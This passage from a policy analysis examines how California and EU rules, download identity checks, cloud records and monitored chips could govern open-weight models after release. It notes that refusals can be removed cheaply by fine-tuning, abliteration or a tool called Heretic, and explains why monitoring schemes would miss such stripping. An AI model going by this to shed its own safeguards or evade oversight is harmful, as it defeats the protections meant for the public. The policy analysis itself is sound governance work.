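From 1 January 2027, AB 853 forbids websites that offer model weights for download to "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required marks. This could affect private users indirectly, since anyone looking for an image model with its marks already disabled would have to find it somewhere other than a site that follows the law. It could also change how hosts such as Hugging Face decide which models to remove, which has so far depended largely on their own policies. But a host that doesn't test models may not know which ones break the rule.

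Attorneys for the state, cities and counties can seek $5,000 for each violation. For developers and large online platforms, each day counts as a separate violation, so a year's breach could cost about $1.8 million. The clause on daily violations does not mention hosting sites, so it is unclear how the penalty would grow for a site offering hundreds of unmarked models. No enforcement action seems to have become public in the Act's first two months.

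From January 2027, large social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites must also look for standard provenance data in what users post, show people what they find and avoid knowingly removing it. In August 2026 the State Assembly was considering another bill, AB 2713, that would rework these duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Such rules would make users who post marked images easier to notice, but not users who keep their images private.

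From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must mark photographs and recordings by default, where technically feasible. If most genuine pictures eventually carried a mark, an unmarked one would look more suspicious. That would take many years, because old cameras will remain in use and people can still remove marks for innocent reasons.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and to make the marks effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of a European working group on the rules, who called them aligned with California's and gave the same start date, 2 August 2026. But the European duty includes text, so it could in principle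 apply to phishing emails. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The marking duty applies to free and open-source systems. A developer who publishes only weights might still avoid it, because the Act's preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A home user who adds those parts also faces little legal risk, because the Act's duties on people who use AI systems do not apply to individuals using them for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Fraudsters could not rely on that exemption, but the authorities would have to identify them before enforcing the duties.

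The EU also has rules for people who modify general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties as a provider cover only the modification.

By that test, Cursor would probably count as a provider in the EU, since it says it used about three times as much computing power to train Composer 2 as went into the base model. Someone who removes a model's safeguards would use far less than the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a user removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens and the user needs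 500,000, one ten-millionth of that. Abliteration may need even less computing power. The guidelines' test is based on the computing power a modification took, which is a sensible guide to how much a model's abilities might have changed but a poor guide to whether it has lost its safeguards.

Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognises how difficult it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and instead encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

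### Identity checks before download

Since neither law reaches people who use models privately at home, some proposals would gather information earlier, when people obtain the model. Özcan and colleagues suggest that most models should stay freely available, but that developers should let only verified researchers download models that are both unusually dangerous and scientifically valuable. They cite two biomedical collections, dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give access to sensitive data only to researchers who meet security standards.

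Identity checks would make a fingerprint more useful, because a developer could then give each approved researcher a differently marked copy, as OML 1.0 does with hosts. Researchers have careers to lose, so the marks might deter them from leaking the model.

One leak is enough to make the model available to everyone. If each of 1,000 approved researchers independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be

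1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

These figures are invented, and a strict programme could probably do better. With 20 recipients, the chance would be only 4 per cent, but far fewer people could study the model. The same calculation applies to data collections such as UK Biobank, though someone who steals health records gains less from spreading them widely.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that access programmes need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. They also accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release. Withholding those models would leave most of the world without them, but they suggest it might still be the safest course. People who value openness have good reason to object. GitHub reported a surge in 2024 in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it linked indirectly to the availability of open AI tools, and many of these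 contributors may not have a university to vouch for them. Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding who may have unrestricted models, and his objection applies even more strongly to a list of approved people.

Privacy law could also limit identity checks. SB 1000 forbids developers to require personal information for access to their AI systems, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Legislators probably had users of websites and verification tools in mind, and it isn't clear how a court would apply the rule to downloads. But a developer who asked Californians for identity documents before letting them download an image model might have to defend the request.

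Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, which let researchers use a model without receiving its weights. The sandbox operator is likely to see attempts at misuse and can shut them down. However, researchers studying how easily a model's safeguards can be removed may need the weights, and a model available only through a sandbox is no longer open-weight in any useful sense.

All these measures depend on other developers adopting them too. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If a user can choose between a model that requires a passport and a similar one that doesn't, the check will mainly record people who don't plan to misuse the model.

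### Records kept by computing providers

Some people run large models on rented computers, and cloud companies could keep better records of who these customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained certain powerful models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement.

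A rule like this is better suited to detecting a company or government training a new model than someone removing the safeguards from an existing one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which a cloud company can easily notice. Heretic can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, which would look like a short, ordinary job in the cloud company's records.

The cloud company would have to inspect customers' files, and perhaps their prompts, to notice the stripping. It could then test the model, as a host such as Hugging Face could. But its customers include hospitals, law firms and security testers, who pay partly for confidentiality. Many of them could not lawfully let the company read their data, and encryption designed to keep the company out would make inspection impossible.

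Identity records alone are less intrusive and would still help an investigation that began elsewhere. If the police traced an attack to a rented server, a verified name would be much more useful than the name of the model. The records could deter some users from renting, but anyone with a suitable computer could run the model at home instead. Others might use stolen accounts, as APT28 probably did.

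### Hardware that reports what it runs

A more drastic proposal is to have the chips in home computers record or report the models they run. Supporters of monitored hardware, however, mostly have large data centres in mind. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, come from few suppliers and can be counted, so they share several features that made nuclear material suitable for inspection. A treaty limiting the training of very large models could plausibly rely on sealed chips and visiting inspectors, since a state would find it harder to hide 50,000 chips than one copy of a model.

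In private use, the chip would first have to recognise a model whose safeguards had been removed. Neither a hash nor a lineage test would show this reliably, so the chip would have to read the user's requests and the model's answers, which would amount to surveillance of private writing.

Alternatively, the chip could report every model that lacked an approved signature. This would catch most stripped models, but also every model that a student, hobbyist or company had adapted for their own use. The false alarms would be like those from scanning email, except that each one would concern what somebody was doing in private. Whoever approved the signatures would also decide which models people could run without being reported.

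A chip can't report anything while the computer is offline, but it could store the record for an inspector to collect later. The IAEA's film cameras worked this way in the 1980s, recording storage ponds for inspectors who came every two or three months. Nobody has an agreement to visit home users, though, so the record would matter mainly after the police had seized the computer, when they could usually examine the model anyway. The record would add most if the user had deleted the model and the record had survived. This is perhaps the strongest argument for such hardware, because deleting the model is otherwise an easy way for a home user to remove the risk of being caught.

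Old hardware would also remain in use. If owners replaced 15 per cent of their graphics cards each year, chosen at random, 0.85⁵ or about 44 per cent of the original cards would still be running after five years. People who wanted to avoid monitoring would keep their old cards longer or buy second-hand, and manufacturers in countries without the rule could still sell unmonitored ones. Everyone who bought a new card would bear the costs years before the measure had much effect on the people it was meant to deter.
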